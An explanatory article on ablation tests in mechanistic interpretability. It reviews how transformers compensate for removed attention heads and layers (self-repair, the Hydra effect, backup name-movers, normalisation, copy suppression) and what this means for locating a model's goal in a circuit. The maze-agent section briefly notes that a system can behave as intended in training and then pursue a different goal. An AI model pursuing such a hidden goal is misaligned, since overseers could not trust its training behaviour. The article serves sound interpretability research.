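# Self-repair and the Hydra effect: what ablation tests can show about where a model's goal is located

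## What is an ablation test of a goal circuit?

In neural network research, ablation means removing one part of a trained network and measuring what the network then does worse. If the network loses one ability and little else, researchers infer that the ability depended on the removed part. Ablation is a standard method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs by studying their internal parts.

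Self-repair complicates ablation tests in language models. It occurs when researchers remove a part that seems to matter and later parts change their output in a way that offsets the loss. This happens often, and much of the behaviour survives. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave that name to the case in which a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is removed. The offset can be large. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed three attention heads that help GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, write the correct name in a sentence-completion task. The model's margin in favour of that name fell by only 0.28 from its original 2.57.

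Some researchers claim that a network has a goal and that the goal is located in a particular circuit. An ablation test checks this by removing the circuit and seeing whether the goal-directed behaviour stops. If the behaviour continues, either the claim was wrong or something else in the network compensated for the loss, and the result alone does not show which.

### Components and the residual stream

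Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each token position the residual stream. The stream itself does no computing. A layer "reads" from the stream by taking its input through one linear projection, and "writes" to it by adding its output through another.

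Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both add their outputs to the stream. An attention head moves information between token positions by giving each available position a weight, taking the weighted mixture of what those positions hold, and adding the result at the current position. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their outputs add up. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector scaled by how active the neuron is. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, use "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, a whole MLP layer or a single neuron.

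After the last layer the model normalises the stream, which amounts to dividing it by its own overall size, and multiplies the result by a matrix that yields one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function then turns them into probabilities for the next token. Since the stream is a sum and the last multiplication is linear, the logit of any given token is a sum as well:

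logit = contribution of component 1 + contribution of component 2 + … + a constant

This holds exactly only if the normalisation divisor stays fixed. Removing a component usually changes the size of the residual stream, which changes the divisor and rescales every other component's contribution.

### Three ways to remove a component

To ablate an attention head in a running model, a researcher has to replace its output with another vector of the same length, because later layers take a vector of a fixed length as input. For example, with the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the researcher might replace the output of a head that copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

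- Zero ablation substitutes zeros, so the head adds nothing at all.
- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many prompts, so the head adds a blur of names that favours none of them.
- Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on some other prompt, so the head adds "Alice", from a sentence about Alice.

The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets a component's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the removal of heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Wang, Variengien and colleagues preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average across prompts, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Their study of the Mary-and-John sentences in GPT-2 small became the field's standard case. They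 argued that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a component's average output as a constant offset. Mean ablation removes the information about which name a head puts forward in a given prompt, but keeps the head's general tendency to put forward a name.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads that emerge in reasoning models during later training, uses zero ablation rather than mean ablation. Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its variation, while the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. With zero ablation, a large effect counts only as evidence that the heads are necessary under complete removal.

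The advantage of resampling is that it substitutes a value the component really produces. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, uses resampling instead of zeros or means. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, add that a well-chosen second prompt lets the researcher change one thing and keep the rest the same. If the model is completing "The Colosseum is in" and the substitute comes from "The Louvre is in", the landmark changes but the language and the type of question don't.

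### Direct, indirect and total effect

Removing a component can change a model's output in two ways. The component's own contribution to the logit disappears, and later components that used its output as part of their input may behave differently. McGrath and colleagues distinguish these with three terms from the study of causality. The direct effect is the change in the output when the researcher alters one component and holds ("freezes") all the others at their outputs from the intact run. The total effect is the change when all later components can respond. The indirect effect is the change when the researcher restores the component but gives the others their outputs from the ablated run.

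In an invented example of how far these can diverge, the correct token has a logit of 5.0. Component A supplies 2.0 of this, a later component B supplies 1.0, and the rest of the model supplies 2.0. The normalisation divisor stays fixed.

| | Intact run | A ablated, B frozen | A ablated, B free to respond | A restored, B as in the ablated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
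| Rest | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Logit | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Change | | −2.0 (direct) | −0.6 (total) | +1.4 (indirect) |

An ordinary ablation experiment measures only the total change, −0.6. A researcher who relied on that number would rate A as a minor component, although it supplied two fifths of the logit. Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by subtracting the direct change from the total change, which gives 1.4 in the table. In their own example, a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3.

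B could just as well have depended on A's output. If ablating A had cut B's contribution from 1.0 to 0.2, the total effect would have been −2.8, larger than the direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, and it is what one would naively expect from removing a part from a working machine.

A total effect of exactly zero is even harder to interpret, as a toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows. The output is y = x + f, where x is the component's signal, equal to the input u in an intact run, and f is a later component's response. If f is always −x, the later component cancels the signal, and y is 0 whatever the value of x. If f is instead 0 when x is intact and u when x has been altered, then setting x to zero leaves y equal to u, because the later component replaces the missing signal. Setting x to zero therefore has no effect on y in either case, even though x never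 affects the output in the first case and supplies all of it in the intact run of the second.

### What makes a circuit a goal circuit

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation that is responsible for some behaviour. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, which together detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the other name. They say a circuit should perform the task as well as the whole model does, and should include every component the model uses for the task and no others.

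A goal circuit claim adds that the circuit represents a target, meaning an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, and that the behaviour follows this target across situations. In an agent that finds cheese in mazes, a circuit that produces "turn right at the second junction" has no target in this sense, even if turning right leads to the cheese, because the agent would still turn right if the cheese were moved. A circuit is a candidate goal circuit if its activity marks the cheese's position and this marking determines the agent's route in layouts that weren't used in training.

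Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made a claim of this kind about a real agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They found eleven channels that track the cheese in the maze. (The agent is an image-processing network, not a transformer, and a channel is a grid of activations laid over the picture of the maze.) They looked inside the network because a system can behave as intended during training and then competently pursue something else, so its behavior in familiar situations is a poor guide to its goal.

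Such a claim also predicts what happens when the researcher replaces the channels' activations instead of removing them. If the replacements come from another maze with the cheese in the same place, the agent's behaviour should not change. If the cheese was elsewhere in that other maze, the agent should move as though the cheese were at that location in the current maze. A name-copying head passes a similar test, since the model will favour "Alice" if the head's output is replaced with its output from a sentence about Alice. But the goal claim also requires the same altered target to produce different moves in different mazes, each suited to reaching that target.

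### The test, and what it assumes

An ablation test starts with a claim that a certain set of units carries a goal, such as the agent's goal of reaching the cheese.

1. Fix the units, the measure and the mazes in advance. The cheese should lie in many different places, and each maze should have a fork where the way to the cheese parts from the way to anywhere else the agent tends to go.
2. Run the intact agent. Record how often it makes for the cheese, and how well it does other things, such as moving about without getting stuck.
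3. Ablate the units at every step and run the same mazes again.
4. Repeat with an equal number of units from outside the set.

If the units carry the goal, removing them should end the cheese-seeking and leave the agent's other abilities intact, while removing the control units should harm neither the seeking nor the other abilities. A wandering agent will sometimes reach the cheese by chance, so a fair baseline for judging whether the seeking has ended is how often the agent enters that square when there is no cheese on it.

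*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports such an experiment on a transformer, though for a skill and not a goal. Zeroing four first-layer heads cut accuracy on the target task from 0.843 to 0.151, while the model's general prediction error rose only from 1.706 to 1.823. Zeroing four other heads raised that error almost as much, to 1.802, but left accuracy at 0.847, so the effect on the task was highly selective. Zeroing one of the original four heads alone cut accuracy to 0.596, but zeroing any of the other three alone left it at 0.772 or higher, so anyone testing one head at a time would have thought those three nearly dispensable. The four separate losses add up to 0.366, compared with a loss of 0.692 when all four heads were zeroed together.

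The prediction about the cheese follows from the claim about the units only if the removal is clean, the measure tracks the goal, and nothing else compensates for the missing units.

Ablation removes a component cleanly less often than the term suggests. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where later layers lose information about the input, from spoofing, where the substitute value gives them false or contradictory information. To estimate how much damage each causes, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component. For the median component on the Mary-and-John task, this constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Because the constant also holds no information about the prompt, they attribute all the extra damage from the other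 methods to spoofing. On this account, an agent could stop seeking cheese merely because the ablation gave its later layers false or contradictory information.

A removal can also take away too little. If the units emit a signal of the same strength in every maze, roughly "cheese attracts", mean ablation keeps that signal and deletes only what varies, such as where the cheese is. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the general point with a scale for the signal that separates true statements from false ones in a model, where +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal of the opposite statement. Zero and mean ablation set the signal to a value that varies with the prompt, and resampling should set it to the other prompt's value, so an ablation meant to remove the signal may instead halve or reverse it.

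The agent that Mini and colleagues studied heads for the cheese in some mazes and in others for the top right-hand corner, where the cheese always lay during training. If the test mazes have the cheese in that corner, the agent could lose all its cheese-seeking and still reach the cheese. The agent's preferred move at the fork is a better measure than whether it arrives, because the network runs afresh at each step and the agent can correct a wrong turn later. Failing to reach the cheese does not show that the goal is gone either, since the agent may no longer be able to see the cheese or steer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results of this kind hold only for the range of inputs tested, which is a problem for a claim about behaviour across situations.

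The remaining assumption is that nothing makes up for the loss. It can fail because later components respond to the removal, as B did in the table. It can also fail without any component changing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this second case to an OR gate with both inputs on, where removing one input doesn't change the output because the other is enough to keep the gate on.

Compensation in this sense happens within a single run of a fixed network. McGrath and colleagues ablate a model that has finished training, and Gong and colleagues work with frozen models, so the weights never change. Only components downstream of the removed one can respond, and once the researcher lifts the ablation, the model computes exactly what it did before. The word "self-repair" can also suggest a different phenomenon, in which a researcher deletes some units, trains the remaining network further, and sees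 the behaviour come back. If an agent goes back to seeking cheese after another round of rewards for finding it, the network was able to relearn the goal, but the deleted units may have been the only place that held it before.

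## How much do models compensate for removed heads and layers?

Wang and colleagues found compensation while checking their account of the Mary-and-John task, which they call indirect object identification. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and the right answer is always the name that appears only once. They scored the model by its margin, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56, and a margin of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the repeated one. The model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of cases.

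### The name-movers and their backups

To find the heads that write the answer, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output, one head at a time, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They let the change reach the logits directly but not through any other attention head, so the resulting change in the margin measured the head's own contribution. Three heads, in the tenth and eleventh of the model's twelve layers, raised the margin far more than the rest, and the researchers called them name-mover heads.

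On average, the name-movers give 59% of their attention to the correct name. They also copy what they attend to. The researchers computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. For the name-movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name-movers, attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

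Most types of head in the circuit came in several copies, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers at once, by mean ablation, to check whether they had missed any. The margin fell by only 5%, even though, on their account of the circuit so far, they had removed the heads that promote the right name. They then repeated their search on the ablated model and found other heads writing the answer. They picked the eight with the largest direct influence and called them backup name-mover heads.

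The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Four act much like name-movers, and two attend equally to both names and copy both. One mostly attends to the first mention of the repeated name and copies that, and the last seems to copy the subject of the clause. The "backup" label also describes their role only in this task. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text some backup heads move names even when nothing has been removed, so a head can be a backup in these sentences and an ordinary name-mover elsewhere.

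The circuit was still incomplete with the backup heads included. A complete circuit should respond to any removal as the whole model does, so Wang and colleagues searched for removals to which the two responded differently. After removing some sets of heads, the circuit's margin differed from the model's by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. Heads outside the 26-head circuit therefore matter a good deal once certain parts of it are gone.

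### Where the margin comes from after the removal

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal in 2026 and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after. They used a single sentence template, 96 prompts for each of four random seeds, and zero ablation.

| Direct contribution to the margin | Intact | Name-movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
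| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Margin of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The rest of the model supplies about a quarter of a logit in both runs. Losing the name-movers' 2.52 logits lowered the margin by 0.28, so changes elsewhere in the model offset about 89% of the loss. The margin fell by 11%, compared with 5% in the original experiment. The two experiments used different prompts and replacement values, so their results need not match exactly.

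The backup heads accounted for only about half of the offset, even though their contribution tripled. The other half came from 133 heads not on the list of backups. Together, these heads worked against the correct name in the intact model and in favour of it after the removal. They include the two negative name-movers, whose effect, as Ahmad and colleagues note, weakens when the name-movers are gone. Looking only for heads that take over the removed heads' role would miss much of what kept the margin up.

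The backup heads already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, more than a fifth of what the name-movers supplied. Individual backups can start much closer to zero. One in the eleventh layer went from 0.07 to 0.21 after the ablation.

Compensation also grows as more of the name-movers' output is removed. In a separate series of runs, Gong and colleagues reduced that output in steps of a quarter instead of removing it all at once. The margin fell from 2.58 to 2.50, 2.44, 2.40 and 2.36, so the drop per step shrank from 0.08 to 0.04. The backups' output grew by about 4% at the first step and was 15% larger at full removal, while the output of randomly chosen heads grew by less than 1%.

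Removing the backups as well shows how much the model was relying on them.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If the two groups worked independently, removing all eleven heads should lower the margin by roughly 0.67, the sum of the reductions from removing each head alone. The actual reduction was 1.9 times that, whereas for a random set of eleven heads it roughly matched the sum. Single removals especially understate the contribution of the name-movers. Each adds about 0.84 to the margin on average, but removing one alone lowers the margin by only about 0.10. Removing all eleven heads still left about half the margin, and the model still preferred the correct name in 71% of cases.

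GPT-2 small does not compensate in the same way when other parts of the circuit are removed. Gong and colleagues also removed the heads that steer the name-movers away from the repeated name, and the margin fell by 1.31. Removing the circuit's induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before, lowered it by 1.34. Each removal cut the margin by about half. The small loss from removing the name-movers therefore does not show that the model can compensate for any damage to this circuit.

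### Whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model

The name-mover result came from one small model and one kind of sentence, so it might not have held more widely. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step, which favours networks that can manage without any one part. McGrath and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout may still encourage compensation, but it isn't necessary for it.

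*The Hydra Effect* tested a model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the right continuation is "baseball". It removed one entire attention or MLP layer at a time by resample ablation, replacing the layer's output with substitutes from 15 other prompts. For each prompt, it tracked the logit of the token that the intact model ranked highest.

"The Hydra Effect" measured a layer's importance in two ways. The first passes the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream through the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix, which gives the layer's contribution to the predicted token's logit. This closely approximates the layer's direct effect. The second is the total effect on that logit of ablating the layer.

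McGrath and colleagues found that for most layers and prompts, a layer's direct contribution was larger than the fall in the logit after ablation. In all but the late layers, the two measures were only weakly correlated. Both results are unexpected, because the measures should roughly agree, and where they differ, ablation should give the larger number, since it may also disrupt later layers.

To find out where the missing effect had gone, they read off every layer's direct contribution twice, once in the intact run and once after the ablation. In one example they ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more than before. The remaining attention layers barely changed. Several later MLP layers, which had been lowering the token's logit, lowered it less. The researchers added these changes up:

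compensatory effect = sum over all later layers of (direct effect in the ablated run − direct effect in the intact run)

The sum includes both attention and MLP layers, starting with the MLP layer directly after the ablated attention layer. For the invented components A and B in the earlier table, the sum is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4.

For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensatory effect across all the prompts. At layer 23 of 32, the line accounted for 92% of the variance. How much layer 23 contributes on a given prompt is therefore quite a good predictor of how much the later layers will make up when it is removed. The 92% measures how closely the points follow the line, not the share of the loss that the model recovers.

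That share depends on the slope of the line. A slope of one would mean full recovery, but the slope was below one at every layer past layer 13. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, if a layer contributes 2.0 to the logit on one prompt and 1.0 on another, ablating it lowers the logit by 0.6 and 0.3 respectively.

The result at layer 23 is also weaker evidence for the Hydra effect than its name suggests, because almost all of the response came from MLP layers reducing their opposition and very little came from attention layers contributing more. Later attention layers accounted for considerably more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

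The relation between direct and compensatory effects held only at intermediate depths. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work mainly by supplying information to later layers. The last layers had a direct effect, but few layers came after them to compensate. The experiment also doesn't show whether the compensating layers replace only the lost logit or also the information the ablated layer would have passed on. McGrath and colleagues say distinguishing the two would take more detailed experiments with several ablations at once.

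### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and factual prompts cover only a small part of what a language model does. Rushing and Nanda removed one attention head at a time and ran the models on The Pile, a large, varied text collection. They mostly used a million tokens for the GPT-2 models and the Pythia family (open models trained on The Pile), and fewer for other models, such as Llama-7B. They measured the logit of the actual next token and calculated self-repair as the change in that logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. They used resample ablation with text unrelated to the prompt, so the substitute output has a direct effect close to zero, and the change in direct effect is close to the head's original direct effect with the sign reversed.

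The subtraction includes every change between the two runs, whereas McGrath and colleagues add up the changes layer by layer. In Pythia-1B, Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer, which have no later head or MLP layer to compensate for them. That leaves only the final normalisation, which rescales the logits when a head is removed.

A typical head contributes a lot on only a few tokens. To avoid measuring mostly noise, Rushing and Nanda averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes, but the amount differed widely from head to head. Self-repair was also incomplete. Over the whole text, removing a self-repaired head still made the model's predictions slightly but noticeably worse on average. Rushing and Nanda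 say their results rule out a simple rule such as "all late heads are self-repaired by 70%", so the figure for Chinchilla's middle layers can't be applied to single heads.

Self-repair of the same head also varies widely between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads were self-repaired on average, but the repair on individual tokens ranged from almost none to more than the head's entire contribution. The other two showed no clear relation between a head's contribution and the effect of removing it. One of these often contributed strongly, so Rushing and Nanda suggest that the model may repair some heads almost fully. They had wondered whether the correlations in the Chinchilla experiments were weak because ablating an entire layer is such a large disturbance, but finding weak correlations with single heads too counts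 against that explanation.

When self-repair exceeds the original contribution, the model overcorrects. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token and self-repair is 0.7, the logit ends up 0.2 higher without the head. The ablation then improves the model's prediction, and someone who looked only at that result would wrongly conclude that the head had been making the prediction worse.

This variation makes it hard to state self-repair as a percentage. If a head contributes 0.01 on some token and the logit shifts by 0.2 for any reason, self-repair comes out at about 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. Rushing and Nanda therefore keep only the tokens with the largest direct effects and limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. They warn that both steps change the result. An average of 30% could then mean that the model recovers 30% of the contribution on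 every token, or all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the others. The difference matters to a researcher whose ablation test failed on a handful of prompts.

### Comparing the measurements

| | What they removed | Text | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Three heads together | Sentences from 15 templates | Margin between two names | Margin fell by 5% |
| Gong and colleagues | The same three heads | Sentences from one template | The same margin, and each group's direct contribution | Margin fell by 11%; about 89% of the lost contribution offset |
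| McGrath and colleagues | One whole layer | 1,209 factual prompts | Logit of the model's top token | About 70% restored at middle layers |
| Rushing and Nanda | One head | The Pile | Logit of the actual next token | Partial on average; from almost none to more than all on single tokens |

Compensation is usually partial, and its size depends on the prompt. The name-movers come closest to full compensation, but they are an unusual case. Wang and colleagues chose them because they had the largest positive direct effects on one sentence pattern, and every prompt in the experiment called for the same operation. Rushing and Nanda think repair may be lossless on some narrow sets of prompts like this one, though it isn't on text in general.

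Partial compensation is less of a problem for ablation tests than full compensation would be. McGrath and colleagues point out that an ablation still leaves an effect to detect as long as the model restores less than 100% of what was lost. Rushing and Nanda add that a circuit search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they should stand out even if compensation hides much of their effect.

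This argument seems right for ordinary text, but it fails for the name-movers. Gong and colleagues found wrong sets among 5,000 random sets of three heads whose removal reduced the margin about as much as removing the name-movers. A researcher who ranked sets of three by total effect alone would have no reason to prefer the name-movers, even though they supply nearly all of the margin in the intact model.

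All of these measurements also concern components that write the answer directly to the output. A goal circuit might work differently, representing a target early and relying on later components to turn it into an action. It would then resemble Chinchilla's early layers, which have a large total effect and almost no direct effect, and comparing the two effects would be a poor way to measure compensation. The limited evidence suggests that models compensate less in such cases. Removing the heads that feed the name-movers halves the margin, though this result comes from a single task in a single small model. Rushing and Nanda also mention, as an anecdote, that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to be self-repaired.

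### Newer measurements

For models released since these experiments, the evidence that compensation occurs is better than the evidence about its size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) comes closest to measuring the amount. It examines retrieval heads, which fetch an answer from earlier in the text, and measures repair as the distance between the observed margin and a baseline, which is the margin the model would have if it lost the damaged heads' direct contribution and no other component responded. Repair made up for most of the removed contribution in a model with 410 million parameters, but for a much smaller share in one with 12 billion. The paper also tests quantization, a form of compression that stores numbers less precisely and weakens the heads without switching them off. The observed margin stayed above the baseline in that case too, so compensation can occur without removing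 heads outright.

Researchers have also found self-repair inside individual attention heads. A head computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to one, so lowering one score shifts weight to other positions. If those positions hold similar information, the head's output changes little. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. This differs from a later head or layer making up for an earlier one, because the response starts in the same attention computation as the damage.

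Gong and colleagues also tested eight models other than GPT-2, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they removed four induction heads and ten other heads that they had picked as likely to compensate. This damaged the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence more than removing the same four heads and ten random ones, from 1.9 times as much in the smallest Pythia model to 22 times as much in Qwen. These ratios don't measure how much the ten picked heads had been compensating for the loss of the four, since some of the ten may also be important in the intact model. In three of the eight models, removing the four with the next ten induction heads did even more damage than removing them with the ten picked heads.

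## Which mechanisms produce the compensation?

At least four processes can produce the kind of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured. The final normalisation can enlarge the remaining contributions. Attention heads that opposed the removed signal may oppose it less, and so may individual MLP neurons. Backup heads may also contribute more to the answer.

### Normalisation

Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation alone restored a significant part of the logit lost when they ablated a head. They isolated its effect by freezing all later heads and MLP layers, which they had expected to account for nearly all self-repair.

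The reason is easiest to see for a last-layer head in Pythia-1B, which has only the normalisation after it. Call the final residual stream r, and call the direction that raises the right token's logit L. The normalisation divides the stream by S, which is proportional to the stream's length, so the logit is (r · L) / S. Ablation changes the head's output by some vector d. The stream becomes r + d, and the divisor becomes S′:

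new logit = (r · L) / S′ + (d · L) / S′

The first part is the old logit multiplied by S/S′. The second part is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old divisor and also multiplied by S/S′. Subtracting the old logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the divisor stays the same, the first term is zero and the logit falls by what the head contributed. If the stream shrinks, S/S′ is above 1 and the first term raises a positive logit. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the stream shrank by 5%, the logit would not fall at all, because 9.5 / 0.95 = 10. Rushing and Nanda report that removing a last-layer head can shrink the stream by about 5%.

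Ablation tends to shrink the stream because components that predict the same token write in similar directions. Removing a vector that points along the stream shortens the stream, and a replacement from unrelated text rarely points the same way, so it rarely makes up the lost length. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's own output had been raising it.

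Normalisation has less effect on a margin between two tokens than on a single large logit. For a margin, the first term becomes (S/S′ − 1) × the old margin. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.20 to a logit of 10, but only 0.05 to the margin of 2.57 that Gong and colleagues measured on the Mary-and-John task.

The choice of measure also explains much of the disagreement about how important normalisation is. Rushing and Nanda say it may account for 30% of self-repair, but they calculated this figure by dividing the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total self-repair. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and the model restores 0.6, including 0.3 from normalisation, then normalisation accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. The figure is also an average of capped percentages, so it may not describe a typical token. Rushing and Nanda treat it as a sign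 that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

Ahmad and colleagues found that the new normalization divisor could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution, but they altered activations rather than deleting anything. They asked four chat models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carry more than half of the verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations towards their values for the opposite statement, and in some runs well past them. In three of the models, they tracked one later neuron that had opposed the verdict. In half of the cases, the divisor would have pushed its contribution in the opposite direction from the observed change. All three neurons also switched from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which rescaling by a positive number can't cause.

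The low ceiling is consistent with the intervention, because deleting a large output usually shortens the residual stream vector, whereas replacing it with an equally large output in the opposite direction does not necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalisation matters after deletions, and say their result does not apply to that case.

Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, then repeated the experiment with every normalisation divisor fixed at its value in the intact model. For each remaining head, they measured how much more its removal changed the output after the name-movers were gone than in the intact model. With the divisors fixed, the eight backup heads kept 81% of this increase. The average for the other heads fell from about zero to below zero, so normalisation had been inflating the apparent importance of heads in general.

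| | Intervention | What the percentage is a share of | Due to normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head replaced with its output on unrelated text | The head's direct effect, on the tokens where it is largest | About 30% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | True/false signal moved towards its opposite | The change in one later neuron's contribution | At most 4.5% |
| Gong and colleagues | Three name-movers zeroed | The growth in the backup heads' importance | About 19% |

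These results are compatible. The 30% figure is the most relevant for a researcher who deletes a head and measures the logit of one token, and normalisation is a serious confounder in that case. Normalisation explains much less of what the backup heads do.

### Copy suppression

Some attention heads lower the logit of a token that the model is already predicting. McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 small in *Copy Suppression*. It is one of the two negative name-movers in the Mary-and-John circuit, and it works in three steps:

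1. Earlier heads write "Mary" into the residual stream at the end of the sentence, so the stream already favours "Mary" as the next word.
2. The suppressing head computes a query from this stream and compares it with a key from each earlier position. A stream that favours a token produces a query that matches that same token's key, so the head attends to "Mary" earlier in the sentence.
3. The head writes the reverse of what it attends to, which lowers the logit of "Mary".

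Removing the name-movers weakens the prediction in the first step, so the query no longer matches "Mary" much better than "John". When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name-movers' part of the suppressing heads' input with a neutral baseline, the suppressing heads attended about equally to both names. A head that lowers both names' scores equally doesn't change the difference between them.

Rushing and Nanda give a simple example of how this becomes self-repair. An early component adds 1.0 to a logit, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7, so together they add 0.3. If ablating the early component also stops the later one from subtracting, the logit falls by only 0.3. The direct effect was 1.0, so self-repair is 0.7, although no other component has replaced the early component's contribution.

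This kind of repair can't restore more than the suppressing heads were subtracting before the ablation. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* finds that these heads take 0.41 off the margin in the intact model, or about 9% of it. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads, which fetch the answer, cuts this suppression by 0.32. Ablating more heads could restore at most another 0.09 unless the suppressing heads began to favour the right name.

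### Erasure neurons

MLP layers can oppose earlier components in the same way. McGrath and colleagues called this erasure and found it weakened after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda called the weakening anti-erasure and looked for the neurons responsible for it.

Erasure requires the opposing neuron to depend on the component it opposes. If a third component drives both, ablating the opposed component leaves the neuron's opposition in place, so there is no repair.

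Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens on which that layer repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron with the largest repair. On many tokens, this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and did so less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would not have revealed the neurons that lowered it.

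A few neurons often do much of the repair. Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head in Llama-7B, whose last MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the most active repairing neuron in that layer compensated for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. They picked this neuron separately for each token after seeing the result, so it may differ from token to token.

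The rest of the layer changes too. In the four models tested, about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP layer barely responded, while the other 40% had small changes in both directions that largely cancelled out. The combined repair by the top few neurons can therefore exceed the repair by the whole layer. In three of the models, the neurons that repaired the most were mostly ones that had been opposing the right token. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron had been doing this on average, so other neurons there must have repaired in some other way.

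The repairing neurons also vary from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to suppression neurons, which lower the probability of particular groups of related tokens. Which neurons respond would then depend on which token the ablated head had been promoting. A list of erasure neurons identified on one set of prompts may therefore be of little use on another.

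### Backup heads

Backup heads, unlike suppressing heads, compensate by increasing a positive contribution. They attend to much the same words as the name-movers. Gong and colleagues found that in the intact GPT-2 small, the eight backup heads direct an average of 19% of their attention from the end of the sentence to the correct name, compared with 3% for other heads. One backup head directs 29% of its attention to the name but adds only 0.07 to the margin.

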